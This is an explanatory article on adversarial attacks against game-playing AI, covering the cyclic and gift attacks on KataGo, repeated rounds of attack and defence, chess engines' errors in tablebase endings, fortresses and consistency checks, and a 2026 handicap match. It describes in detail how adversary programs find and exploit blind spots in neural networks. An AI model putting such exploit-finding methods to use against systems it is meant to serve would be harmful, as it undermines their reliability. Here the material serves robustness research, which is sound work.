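From December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games began from positions in which a ring was already under attack. Wu chose these from the adversary's games and spent hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. As players found new ring positions, he raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. KataGo's evaluation of many of these positions changed greatly within two months, which is further evidence that they had almost never occurred in its earlier training.

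The original adversary won only 5.9 per cent of games against the May 2023 KataGo network when KataGo didn't search, and none of 400 when it did. Wang and colleagues then continued the adversary's training against the retrained networks, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but now formed them in the middle of one side instead of in a corner. Its win rate against the old, undefended KataGo fell from 97 to 56 per cent.

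Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with KataGo's networks of December 2023 and May 2024, and with their own defence, described below. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each program, including the transformer. The last column compares the total computing used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the total used to train its victim.

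| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's wins | Adversary's computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
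| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The paper's introduction summarises the first defence more dramatically, reporting that retraining the adversary raised its win rate from 0 to 92 per cent using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence. It does not state how much KataGo searched. The results at 4,096 visits and above are a better guide, because that much search is closer to how people use KataGo when they want it to play well.

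By May 2024, Wu had added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. The cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7 per cent of the compute KataGo's own training had used by then. It then won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, using a larger, more oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

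Pelrine also learned some of these attacks. The one designed for the December 2023 network took him more than 20 attempts with the network at 512 visits, because he had to combine several delicate shapes. But he beat the same network with the larger ring on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

One of the adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against the December 2023 network learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing, an attack that doesn't use a ring. To encourage exploration, they started its training from an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet settled on rings.

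Normally such a gift loses KataGo very little. The adversary plays one stone to capture the two, and KataGo captures that stone back, a sequence Go players call "sending two, returning one". But here the recapture would return the whole board to its position before the gift, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that, without the recapture, one of its dead groups comes back to life and KataGo loses the game.

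KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids. That input presumably comes too late, since the recapture only becomes illegal after KataGo has given the stones away. Wu found that the network's outputs for these positions didn't change when he switched to a different version of the superko rule. He thinks this is because the choice of version almost never matters. Similar shapes also turn up fairly often in ordinary games, where players place the stones in a different order and the exchange is harmless. The network seems to have learned that the exchange is always harmless.

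Wu describes the gift attack as exploiting a blind spot two or three moves deep, so search can correct it much more easily than the misjudgement of rings. An attacker can make a ring harder to save by putting more moves between KataGo's last chance to rescue it and the capture, whereas the gift's consequences always arrive within a few moves. The gift attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but became far less effective above about 1,000.

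The two attacks also depend on KataGo's search in different ways. A cyclic attack works best if KataGo hardly considers the area around the ring. The gift attack works only if KataGo considers the area enough to choose a move there, but not enough to work out what follows. Pelrine managed this when KataGo played without search, but failed when it used 256 and 512 visits.

Adding positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training cut the attack's success rate from 91 per cent to zero over 200 games. This may be a real cure, because KataGo has much less to learn about the gift than about rings. But Tseng and colleagues don't report training a new gift adversary against the updated network, and the original cyclic attack's success rate had also fallen to zero before someone retrained that adversary.

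### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu kept the share of ring positions small to protect KataGo's ordinary play, but Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some strength for a better defence. They trained the June 2022 network and the original adversary in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once KataGo stopped improving, the adversary trained against the new version. After nine rounds, KataGo was about 107 Elo points weaker than when it started, though still far stronger than any person.

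KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary, winning over 95 per cent of games at 256 visits but rarely all of them. The ninth adversary then beat the final KataGo in 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

KataGo lost to new attacks, but each version still beat all the earlier adversaries when it searched, probably because their games stayed in its training data throughout. This rules out forgetting as the reason KataGo didn't learn what the attacks had in common. It wasn't learning to avoid rings in one corner, then forgetting this when the adversary moved to another.

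To a human, the new attacks look like the old ones. Some of the adversaries built a small living group inside the ring, others built a very large group or one with kos, and the ninth made a small diamond. Tseng and colleagues think that anyone who knew how to beat one of these adversaries would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

They also trained two adversaries that had taken no part in the nine rounds. Both found new versions of the cyclic attack. One left many of its own stones a single move from capture, then threatened to cut the ring at a weak link. KataGo defended the link and so filled the ring's last liberty, though it could have saved everything by capturing one of the loose stones. The other adversary opened the game by passing several times. At 512 visits the two adversaries won 81 and 91 per cent of their games, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096.

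Wu attributes the lack of progress to the many ways in which fights involving rings can vary. The ring can be large or small, with a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled. Either side may have extra liberties from a ko, and there can be a ring within the ring. Together, these features produce an enormous number of cases. KataGo learns to handle equivalent fights without rings from millions of games of self-play, but this knowledge carries over poorly to rings. Each adversary stops exploring once it has found a case or two that KataGo gets wrong, so KataGo learns only those cases from its games.

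The ninth adversary also won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against a different program, the December 2023 KataGo, which it had not trained against. Wu's hand-picked positions and the nine rounds of attack and defence evidently missed some of the same cases.

### How much harder have attacks become?

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 72 per cent of games against the undefended KataGo at ten million visits. No published attack on a retrained KataGo has won more than 56 per cent at 65,536 visits, about 150 times less search. Wang and colleagues found that their adversary improved much more slowly against a retrained network. They estimated that it would need about 10,000 GPU-days of further training to win 90 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, several times the total used for the original attack.

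That estimate now looks high, because 293 GPU-days were enough to reach a 75 per cent win rate against a network with a further year of retraining. But the amount of training an attack needs depends heavily on luck. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network took nearly four times as much additional training and ended up weaker. Tseng and colleagues think this was because it got stuck on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve, not because the December network was harder to beat. An adversary may therefore fail just because its training began from a poor starting point.

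The percentages in the table also make attacks look easier than they are, because they compare the adversary's training with all of KataGo's training. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries' additional training took 5,114 GPU-days and KataGo's took 282, so finding a new attack took about 18 times as much computation as learning to resist it once it was known. Even so, KataGo has to resist every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

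Tseng and colleagues therefore see faster ways of finding attacks as one route to a robust program, since KataGo could then train against far more of them. Another is to replace self-play with training against a population of opponents. One such method, policy-space response oracles, repeatedly trains a new opponent to beat a mixture of the existing ones, then adds it to the population. DeepMind used a league of rival programs in a similar way for the video game StarCraft II. DeepNash, its program for the board game Stratego, instead changes the learning rule so that play moves towards a strategy no opponent can exploit. A defender could also keep learning while it is under attack, so that the attacker would have no fixed target to practise on.

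Tseng and colleagues tested none of these in Go. The nine rounds were a small step towards population training. Their result isn't encouraging, but nine closely related adversaries are a very narrow population. Scientific American reports that Adam Gleave, a co-author of both attack studies, expects such weaknesses to be "difficult to eliminate".

### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest KataGo network with a published test of this kind. That same month, KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues left out because they would have had to rework their attack software. Training has continued, and in 2026 the developers added support for transformers, which they consider much stronger for the same amount of computing.

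As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. The older attacks probably do badly against them, as they did against each earlier network that had trained on positions from those attacks. Every retrained network that researchers seriously attacked up to May 2024 lost to some new version of the cyclic attack, so a new adversary would probably find another. But a transformer trained on ring positions would be a new kind of opponent. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat had not trained on Wu's special positions, and the KataGo networks that had were all convolutional.

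## Where do chess programs exceed human understanding, and where do they fail?

Nobody knows the correct result of most Go positions, so people usually notice a Go program's mistakes only when an opponent punishes them. In chess, tablebases give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. Researchers can use them to see perfect play in these positions and measure how far a program falls short of it.

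### Wins that nobody can explain

Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built one of the first tablebases in the late 1970s, for king and queen against king and rook. ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, a memoir by the chess journalist Frederic Friedel, describes the method. Thompson's program listed all 1.9 million legal positions with these pieces and marked each checkmate with a 0. Working backwards, it gave a position a 1 if the player to move could give mate at once, and a 2 if every legal move led to a position already marked. It continued until it could mark no more positions. The highest number was 61 half-moves, so the hardest win takes 31 moves.

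Grandmasters thought this ending was easy until they had to win it against perfect defence. Walter Browne, a US champion, failed, and so did Kasparov and his rival Anatoly Karpov in a hurried attempt after a tournament round. Peter Leko, then 14, also failed at first, but he worked out a method in bed that night and won the next morning. Perfect play that baffles grandmasters can therefore still follow a method that a gifted player can work out.

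Nobody has found such a method for the longest wins. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reports that the longest known mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. White has a queen and a pawn, and Black has a rook, a bishop and a knight. After six moves White promotes the pawn to a knight instead of a second queen, and the difficult part begins. White's king visits 52 of the 64 squares, while Black's king moves between the edges and the centre. Marc Bourzutschky, a physicist, has since found an eight-piece position in which White needs 584 moves to give mate or reach a simpler won ending. In a tournament, the defender could draw either position, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

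Friedel once tested Kasparov and four leading analysts on a win of about 200 moves. He showed them two positions from the middle of it, told them that White needed eight accurate moves to get from one to the other, and asked only which came first. After a few minutes they gave up, laughing, and told him that the two positions looked "exactly equivalent."

Much shorter wins can be just as hard to understand. *Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010), a blog post, discusses a position that could nearly have arisen in that year's world championship match between Viswanathan Anand and Veselin Topalov. White can force mate in 99 moves, but only by first moving the king one square sideways, "a move neither of us understands".

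A human plan, such as driving the enemy king to the edge, covers thousands of positions with one rule. A tablebase has no such rules, only a separate entry for each position. There may be an undiscovered rule behind the 549-move win, or the win may have no explanation much shorter than the list of moves. Either way, the win is better evidence of how complicated chess is than of how a clever machine reasons, because it was found by exhaustive enumeration, without judgement.

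Tablebases have also settled arguments about famous games. In 2025 Bourzutschky and the free chess site Lichess published a partial set for eight pieces, which Lichess' *Op1* describes. It covers only 1.3 per cent of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece positions that players reach. It confirms that at one point in the ninth game of his 1984 match with Karpov, Kasparov's only drawing move was a bishop retreat into the corner. Analysts had taken about thirty years to establish this.

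### A bug that looked like foresight

Without a tablebase, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or wrong. In the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, Kasparov was already winning when the machine played a rook move with no visible purpose on move 44. It resigned one move later. That night Kasparov and his team analysed the more natural rook move and found that it would have led to checkmate more than twenty moves later. Kasparov concluded that Deep Blue had calculated this too.

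Nate Silver gave another explanation in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told him that a bug had left the program unable to choose a move, so a safeguard picked a legal one at random. The team fixed the bug the next day. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon judged to be a draw, and he later lost the match.

The bug is fairly well attested. Campbell was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing fault, though he was speaking some fifteen years later. There is much weaker evidence for the popular claim that the random move unnerved Kasparov and made him lose the match. That claim rests mainly on the order of events, and Kasparov's complaints at the time were about Deep Blue's play in the second game, which he found suspiciously human.

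### Leela's mistakes in simple endings

Researchers can use a tablebase to determine whether a strange move is good. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on nine types of ending with three or four pieces. The test included every position in which the choice of move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was still correct.

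They compared a strong network with one from the very beginning of training. Each first played the move its policy network rated most probable, then chose again with a search of 400 visits. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions in all, gives these totals:

| Network | Search | Mistakes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | 2,061,880 | 1 in 10 |
| Early | 400 visits | 171,936 | 1 in 120 |
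| Strong | None | 47,581 | 1 in 430 |
| Strong | 400 visits | 714 | 1 in 29,000 |

In the three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes without search and none with it.

Training and search each removed most of the mistakes, but not the same ones. In the ending of queen against rook, a search of 400 visits corrected every mistake in positions where the result was only a few moves away, and all the remaining errors were in positions where it was many moves away. Without search, the network did worst at distances from the result that few positions have, which fits the evidence from Go that networks are weakest on positions that are rare in their training.

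A little search can also make a program's choice of move worse. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. Leela's policy network slightly preferred the pawn move, but its value network gave a better score to the position after the king move. With up to 1,600 visits, the search followed the value network and chose the king move. It found the win at about 2,200 visits and played the pawn move from 2,700 onwards. In another position, it took about 12,000 visits.

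*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added Stockfish and some five-piece endings. The programs' most surprising errors came in positions where White has a queen and a rook against a single pawn and can force a win. Without search, Leela failed to choose a winning move in 1.14 per cent of these positions and Stockfish in 0.26 per cent. In 87 per cent of Stockfish's failures, White was already attacking the pawn, a situation a club player would rarely get wrong.

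However, both programs played at a rating of 2,850, far below Stockfish's full strength, and nobody uses either without search. With 400 visits, both made far fewer mistakes in the endings that the team retested. In serious play, an engine with a tablebase makes none of these mistakes.

### The horizon effect

In the horizon effect, a program that stops searching at a certain depth can't distinguish a loss it has avoided from one it has only postponed. Suppose Black's bishop is trapped and White will capture it on the sixth half-move from now, the last one the program searches. If Black first attacks White's queen with a pawn, and White spends a move taking that pawn, the bishop falls on the eighth half-move instead. The search now includes the loss of the pawn but not of the bishop, so the program gives up the pawn. It may give up another on the next turn, and it eventually loses the bishop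 too. Some of AlphaGo's pointless threats in the game it lost to Lee Sedol probably had the same cause.

The same limit can mislead people who rely on engines. Vladimir Kramnik lost the eighth game of his 2004 world championship match against Leko after preparing an opening with one. According to an account quoted in *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), the engine had evaluated Kramnik's position as winning, but a longer calculation would have shown that Leko's attack on the king was faster than Kramnik's passed pawn.

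Current engines solve that position easily. They extend their search along checks and captures, so they miss a loss only if it is much further away or starts with much quieter moves. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* describes a position where an engine finds the winning rook move but rates Black as only slightly better, while the tablebase shows that Black is winning. Someone who trusted the engine's score would probably stop looking for the win.

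Programs like Leela search some lines more deeply than others. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Leela on a composed puzzle with a forced mate, which it had still not found after examining 60 million positions. It had spent 92.5 per cent of its search on one capture and only 7.4 per cent on the check that begins the mate. The mating line includes a sacrifice when the attacker is already far behind in material, so it looks hopeless until the search reaches the mate. KataGo's search neglects the capture of a ring of stones for a similar reason.

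### Fortresses and the Penrose position

A fortress is a position in which one side is far behind but the other cannot break through. In one of Zahavy and colleagues' examples, Black has a king and three pawns against a king, three pawns and four bishops. All the pawns are blocked. White's bishops all move on light squares, so they can never attack Black's pawns, which stand on dark squares. Black just moves the king back and forth.

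A person can understand without calculating that a position is a draw when the side with more material can't make progress. An engine counts the enormous material advantage, and searching further doesn't lower its estimate because nothing changes. The fifty-move rule eventually makes such a game a draw, but the engine would have to search a hundred half-moves ahead to find this, which is very far when there are bishops that can move almost anywhere.

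Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, publicised an extreme case in 2017, hoping to learn what is special about human thought. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns against White's four pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are shut in behind the pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another. White could capture either rook with a pawn, but this would open the barrier and lose.

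Zahavy and colleagues altered the position to find what makes Stockfish misjudge it. They used a browser version much weaker than the full program. It correctly evaluated the position as a draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two. The researchers suggest that engines start to misjudge such positions once the material advantage passes some threshold.

In most of these positions the misjudgement is harmless, because the stronger side can't lose either, but it can be serious. In one variation, White has only a king, a bishop and four pawns, while Black again has a queen, two rooks and three bishops. The web version rated Black as winning, although White, to move, could force mate in five.

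### A team of AlphaZeros

Zahavy and colleagues tested whether a varied team of players would solve more positions like these than a single AlphaZero. They trained ten players inside one network, with an input label to select the player. Nine players earned a bonus for games in which their pieces stood on different squares from those of their most similar teammate. The bonus fell to zero once a player was different enough, so that the player could concentrate on winning. The tenth player trained only to win. Together, the ten players played as many training games as a single AlphaZero.

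All ten players on the team searched each puzzle separately, and a formula based mainly on their estimates selected one answer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. AlphaZero and each player on the team examined 100 million positions per puzzle, and the other engines had 20 minutes per move. Crystal is a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses.

| Puzzles | AlphaZero | Team's chosen answer | At least one team member | Stockfish 8 | Stockfish 15 | Crystal |
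|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 hard multi-move puzzles | 30 | 42 | 53 | 47 | 51 | 53 |
| 53 fortresses and Penrose positions | 45 | 50 | 55 | 32 | 57 | 58 |
| 200 puzzles from engine enthusiasts | 66 | 78 | 84 | 74 | 88 | 88 |

The team clearly did better than AlphaZero on the largest set. On the fortresses and Penrose positions, its lead was two or three positions out of 53, and the player that trained only to win did just as well without its teammates. Each program was also trained only once at this scale. The team used ten times as much search per puzzle, but this doesn't explain the whole gain. In tests with smaller teams, several different players did better than the best player searching the same number of times. Stockfish 15 did better than the team on all three sets.

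To find out why the puzzles are hard, the team let a smaller AlphaZero start half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its score on the fortresses and Penrose positions rose from 4 to 96 per cent. (Elsewhere the paper gives an AlphaZero of this size 41 per cent before any such training, perhaps because the paper accepts less accurate evaluations there, but the improvement is large either way.) After training on some of the positions, the program solved 88 per cent of unseen variations of them. But when the researchers withheld the best-known Penrose position and all its variations from training, it solved only 12 per cent of those. KataGo's training on rings had a similar result. Both programs quickly learned the examples they practised on through self-play, but not the general idea that a person takes from them.

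The latest published scores on these puzzles are for Stockfish 15, released in 2022. It misjudged more than two-fifths of the fortresses and Penrose positions, even with 20 minutes for each position. Zahavy and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson, in which the best Leela network still failed on some fortresses after a million visits. On others, it chose the right move but misjudged the position. Both programs are now much stronger, and nobody appears to have repeated either test on the 2026 versions. Fortresses are probably still difficult for them, but we can't tell from the old results which positions today's programs get wrong.

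### Two evaluations of the same position

Tablebases and composed puzzles cover only a tiny part of chess. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) found a way to detect errors in positions where nobody knows the right answer. They gave Leela pairs of positions that must have the same value. If it evaluated the two positions very differently, at least one evaluation had to be wrong.

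The tests compared Leela's evaluations across four kinds of paired positions. Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change a position's value. In any position, the two sides can swap places and colours without affecting the value for the player to move. A position also keeps its value when a player makes the only legal move. The value should hardly change when Leela plays the move it recommends, since the evaluation already assumes good play.

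Leela's evaluations ran from −1 for a certain loss, through 0 for a draw, to 1 for a certain win. With 400 visits per position, enough for superhuman play, they differed by more than the stated amounts in these shares of pairs:

| Check | Pairs tested | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
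| Only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Evaluations differed by at least 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a win, for about one in 1,100 of the rotated or reflected boards, and by more than 1 for a handful of pairs. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, the estimate fell to zero because White could now force mate.

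The low figures for swapped sides are probably partly due to the programs' design. Programs of this type turn the board so that the player to move is always at the bottom, so the network receives almost the same input for the original position and the swapped one. They don't make a similar adjustment for a board turned on its side, so the network has to learn each orientation from experience. By contrast, a person who understands how to trap a lone king against one edge with a rook and king can do it against the other three.

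Eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also looked for inconsistencies with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the most promising positions and keeps the best results. It found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random sampling did. Random tests therefore understate what an opponent might find, though an opponent would still have to reach such a position in a game.

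Stockfish failed all four checks too, but later work makes this look less serious. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that repeated similar tests on Stockfish with deeper searches and positions from real games, and found it much more consistent. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain search depth.

### Can an amateur beat a chess program?

Strong players have long tried to exploit engines' weakness in blocked positions. They lock the pawns together so that calculation is little help, then wait for the program to overreach. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, beat the leading engine Rybka this way in an online blitz game in 2008. He later used similar tactics to draw with Mittens, a program on Chess.com. But Nakamura is an elite grandmaster, and Zahavy and colleagues note that such successes have become rarer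 as programs have improved.

No amateur is known to have a repeatable way of beating a current version of Stockfish or Leela at full strength from the normal starting position, and no one has published a chess equivalent of the cyclic attack on KataGo. Someone could memorise a win that a more powerful computer had found against one fixed version, but the memorised moves would stop working as soon as the program chose a different move.

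Zahavy and colleagues suggest that chess is a transitive game, meaning it has no rock-paper-scissors cycles, and that this may be why elaborate ways of choosing training opponents didn't help their team. This is little reassurance that chess programs can withstand attacks, because the cycle in Go also went unnoticed until someone trained an adversary.

Stockfish is better protected against blind spots than KataGo because its search doesn't depend on a policy network to suggest moves, though it still neglects some. This argument doesn't apply to Leela, whose search is much like KataGo's.

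Both programs benefit from the rules of chess. An attacker in Go can spend a hundred quiet moves surrounding a ring of stones and then win the game with one capture. In chess, threats to the king or queen usually take effect within a few moves, where search is strongest. Positions in which nothing happens for fifty moves tend to be draws, so a program that misjudges one usually misses a win rather than losing. Friedel predicts that no program will ever be rated above 4,000, because a sufficiently good defender can always hold a draw, even against a perfect opponent. An amateur trying to beat a program would have to overcome the same defence.

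It is also possible that nobody has tried hard enough to attack a chess program. No reported attack on one seems to have used as much computation as the attack on KataGo. Leela would be the obvious first target.

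## Are these programs superhuman, and how do their mistakes differ from a champion's?

In ordinary play, the best Go programs are much stronger than the best human players. AlphaGo never lost another public game to a person after Lee Sedol beat it in 2016. Wang and colleagues note that ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. KataGo was already beating ELF OpenGo after about a thirtieth of the training KataGo had received by 2022.

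A clean sweep shows who is stronger, but not by how much. Professionals with a one-in-ten chance of winning each game would lose 20 in a row about 12 per cent of the time. Handicap games give a better idea of the gap, because the weaker player can sometimes win them.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, ranked first in the world, played three games against KataGo in Seoul and won two. He had two handicap stones in every game, and White got half a point of compensation instead of the usual 7.5. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *go lives*, that this is worth about 18 points to Black.

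The time limits also favoured Shin. According to *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report on the first game by the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, he had five hours, followed by overtime at 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move on four Nvidia RTX 3090s, graphics cards for home computers, and the rules barred it from calculating during Shin's turns. In a game of 300 moves, that gave it at most 50 minutes. It was still playing at a superhuman level, since 20 seconds on those cards probably allows tens of thousands of visits, far more than the 128 or so it needs to overtake the best human.

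Shin hoped to be about 13 points ahead in the middle of the first game, which he thought would be enough to reach the endgame safely. On the third move, KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance. Shin said afterwards that everything he had prepared had come to nothing within two moves, and that he had felt like asking for a restart. According to Morse, Shin took the odd move as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him, so he played too cautiously and later attacked too hard to make up for it. A small mistake at move 90 meant he had to kill a white group in the centre. He failed, lost a large group of his own and resigned.

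KataGo has a mode for exploiting weaker opponents, but the organisers had left it off. Morse can't explain the third move, which he considers extremely unlikely with that mode off. Shin seems to have seen a plan in a move that may have had none, much as Kasparov did with Deep Blue's random rook move.

In the second game, Shin steered one corner into the Flying Dagger, a complicated sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed. He wanted to fill as much of the board as possible while he was still ahead. Professionals have studied the sequence with programs for years, and Morse says Shin knew the answers by heart. KataGo's search cannot allow for an opponent who has memorised a line that would be very hard to work out at the board. The middle game was harder. 羊城晚报's report on the game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), quotes Shin as saying that at one point he thought he was going to lose.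 He survived the fight and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, almost entirely avoiding fighting. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from a Chinese news site, reports that he had planned this. The two sides mostly divided up territory, and from move 80 he turned his strength at the top and in the centre into a secure lead.

Professionals avoid fights with programs partly because they can't tell whether a program has worked out the result. When it starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, they have to assume that it has. Shin therefore gave up points on purpose to simplify the position, which his 18-point head start allowed him to do.

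### How big is the lead?

Shin's margin in the third game doesn't show that he could hold his own in an even game, an idea that Morse raises but doesn't believe. Shin began about 18 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so he lost roughly seven points, which is about what White normally gets for moving second. But in an even game, he would have no lead to give up to keep things simple, and he would have to enter the fights that he avoided here.

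The match conditions probably helped Shin as well. In training, he had never beaten a program with two stones and had only sometimes won with three. Morse estimates that FineArt, a strong Chinese program, wins about 90 per cent of its two-stone games against professionals, who get a minute per move. If Shin's chance in each game had been 10 per cent, he would have had about a 3 per cent chance of winning at least two out of three. Either his own strength, the five hours and KataGo's settings gave him better odds than that, or he was very lucky.

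Leaving the handicap mode off may have mattered most. KataGo normally searches as if its opponent will reply as well as it would. When it is 18 points behind, that assumption makes nearly every move look hopeless and gives it no reason to prefer moves that a person would find hard to answer. A strong human giving a handicap complicates the game and waits for mistakes. KataGo was trained for handicap mode on games between copies of itself with unequal amounts of search, in which the copy with more search learned which risks the other couldn't punish. After the match, the sponsors said that next year they might turn this mode on and let KataGo calculate during Shin's turns.

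Lee Sedol has had a similar experience since he retired. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* quotes him as saying that he lost to a program even with two handicap stones and "was barely able to win" a later game in which the program had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time.

Many headlines left out the two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* opens by stating that on 21 July Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo. But he had beaten it two days earlier, and Kellin Pelrine had beaten it without a handicap in 2023. The Korean article *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* (강, 2026) has a similar headline, though its photo caption mentions the two stones. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more carefully calls Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, albeit with two stones.

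Chess has handicaps too, in which the stronger side starts without a pawn or a piece. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura lost a four-game match to the engine Komodo by 2½ to 1½, although he started each game with a different small advantage. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it played without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's developers have since trained special networks for games that start without a piece, and these have beaten grandmasters in fast games without a knight. Longer games favour the human, who has more time to find safe exchanges. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent were as strong as itself, so when it is a knight down it evaluates every position as lost. Special training therefore helps for the same reason as KataGo's handicap mode. Both cases suggest that a program's results in handicap games depend on specific preparation as well as strength.

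### Two stones and nine stones

The exploit reverses the direction of the handicap. The table compares results from ordinary play with one of Pelrine's games.

| Human side | Program | Terms | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol, 2016 | AlphaGo | Even | Won 1, lost 4 |
| Ke Jie, 2017 | AlphaGo | Even | Lost 3 |
| Four top-30 professionals | ELF OpenGo | Even | Lost 20 |
| Professionals online | FineArt | Human receives two stones | Wins about one in ten |
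| Shin Jin-seo, 2026 | KataGo | Human receives two stones and far more time | Won 2, lost 1 |
| Kellin Pelrine, 2023 | JBXKata005, a version of KataGo | Human gives nine stones, uses the cyclic attack | Won |

The best player in the world needs an 18-point start to compete with KataGo. A much weaker player who knew the trick gave KataGo nine stones, a start worth very roughly 100 points, and won. This estimate assumes that two stones are worth 18 points. Two stones amount to about one and a half extra moves, since Black would have moved first anyway, and nine stones amount to about eight and a half.

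These were different versions of KataGo, and the 2026 version has had years of training on ring-shaped groups. Nobody used the attack in the July match, and Morse thinks it would have failed. He is probably right about the published attacks, but every retrained KataGo that researchers seriously attacked up to 2024 lost to some new variation.

Morse also thinks that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because its games against itself and other top programs are close. Close games between similar programs are weak evidence for this, since the games would be just as close if the programs shared the same errors and neither side punished them. For years, programs that all misjudged rings played each other without the weakness deciding many games.

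Morse thinks that in this match Shin read sequences of moves at least as accurately as KataGo, but couldn't tell whether one resulting position was a point better than another. KataGo's network makes such judgements far better than any person. Most people expect the opposite, that a machine will be better at calculating and a person better at judgement. His view is one teacher's impression and would be hard to verify, but it fits what the attacks revealed. KataGo relies heavily on a judgement that is usually excellent, so it can go wrong when that judgement is mistaken and only a concrete sequence of moves would show it.

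### What should "superhuman" mean?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program isn't superhuman if strong amateurs can beat it consistently. An earlier version of the post described Go as "unsolved". Several readers objected because in game theory a game is solved only when someone has worked out the result of perfect play, which nobody had done for Go. The author changed the title but kept the main claim.

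Some readers still called KataGo "superhuman", but with a qualification. When someone asked whether Pelrine had played a weakened version of the program, one replied that it was "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

Researchers use "superhuman" in much the same way. Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman in the title of the paper that describes how to beat it, because they mean its average-case strength. People normally rank human players by average strength too. A world champion has the best results against other strong players, and remains champion after losing to someone who has prepared a surprise. If a superhuman program had to be unbeatable by any person with any preparation, nobody could show that a program qualified, because someone might later find a way to win.

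Still, the post has a point, because people take "superhuman" to mean more than average-case strength. They assume that a superhuman program understands everything an amateur does and more. KataGo's results against professionals never tested this assumption, since professionals were trying to play well and had no reason to build rings. "Superhuman" accurately describes KataGo's strength in ordinary play, but the ring attack shows that it has a weakness amateurs don't.

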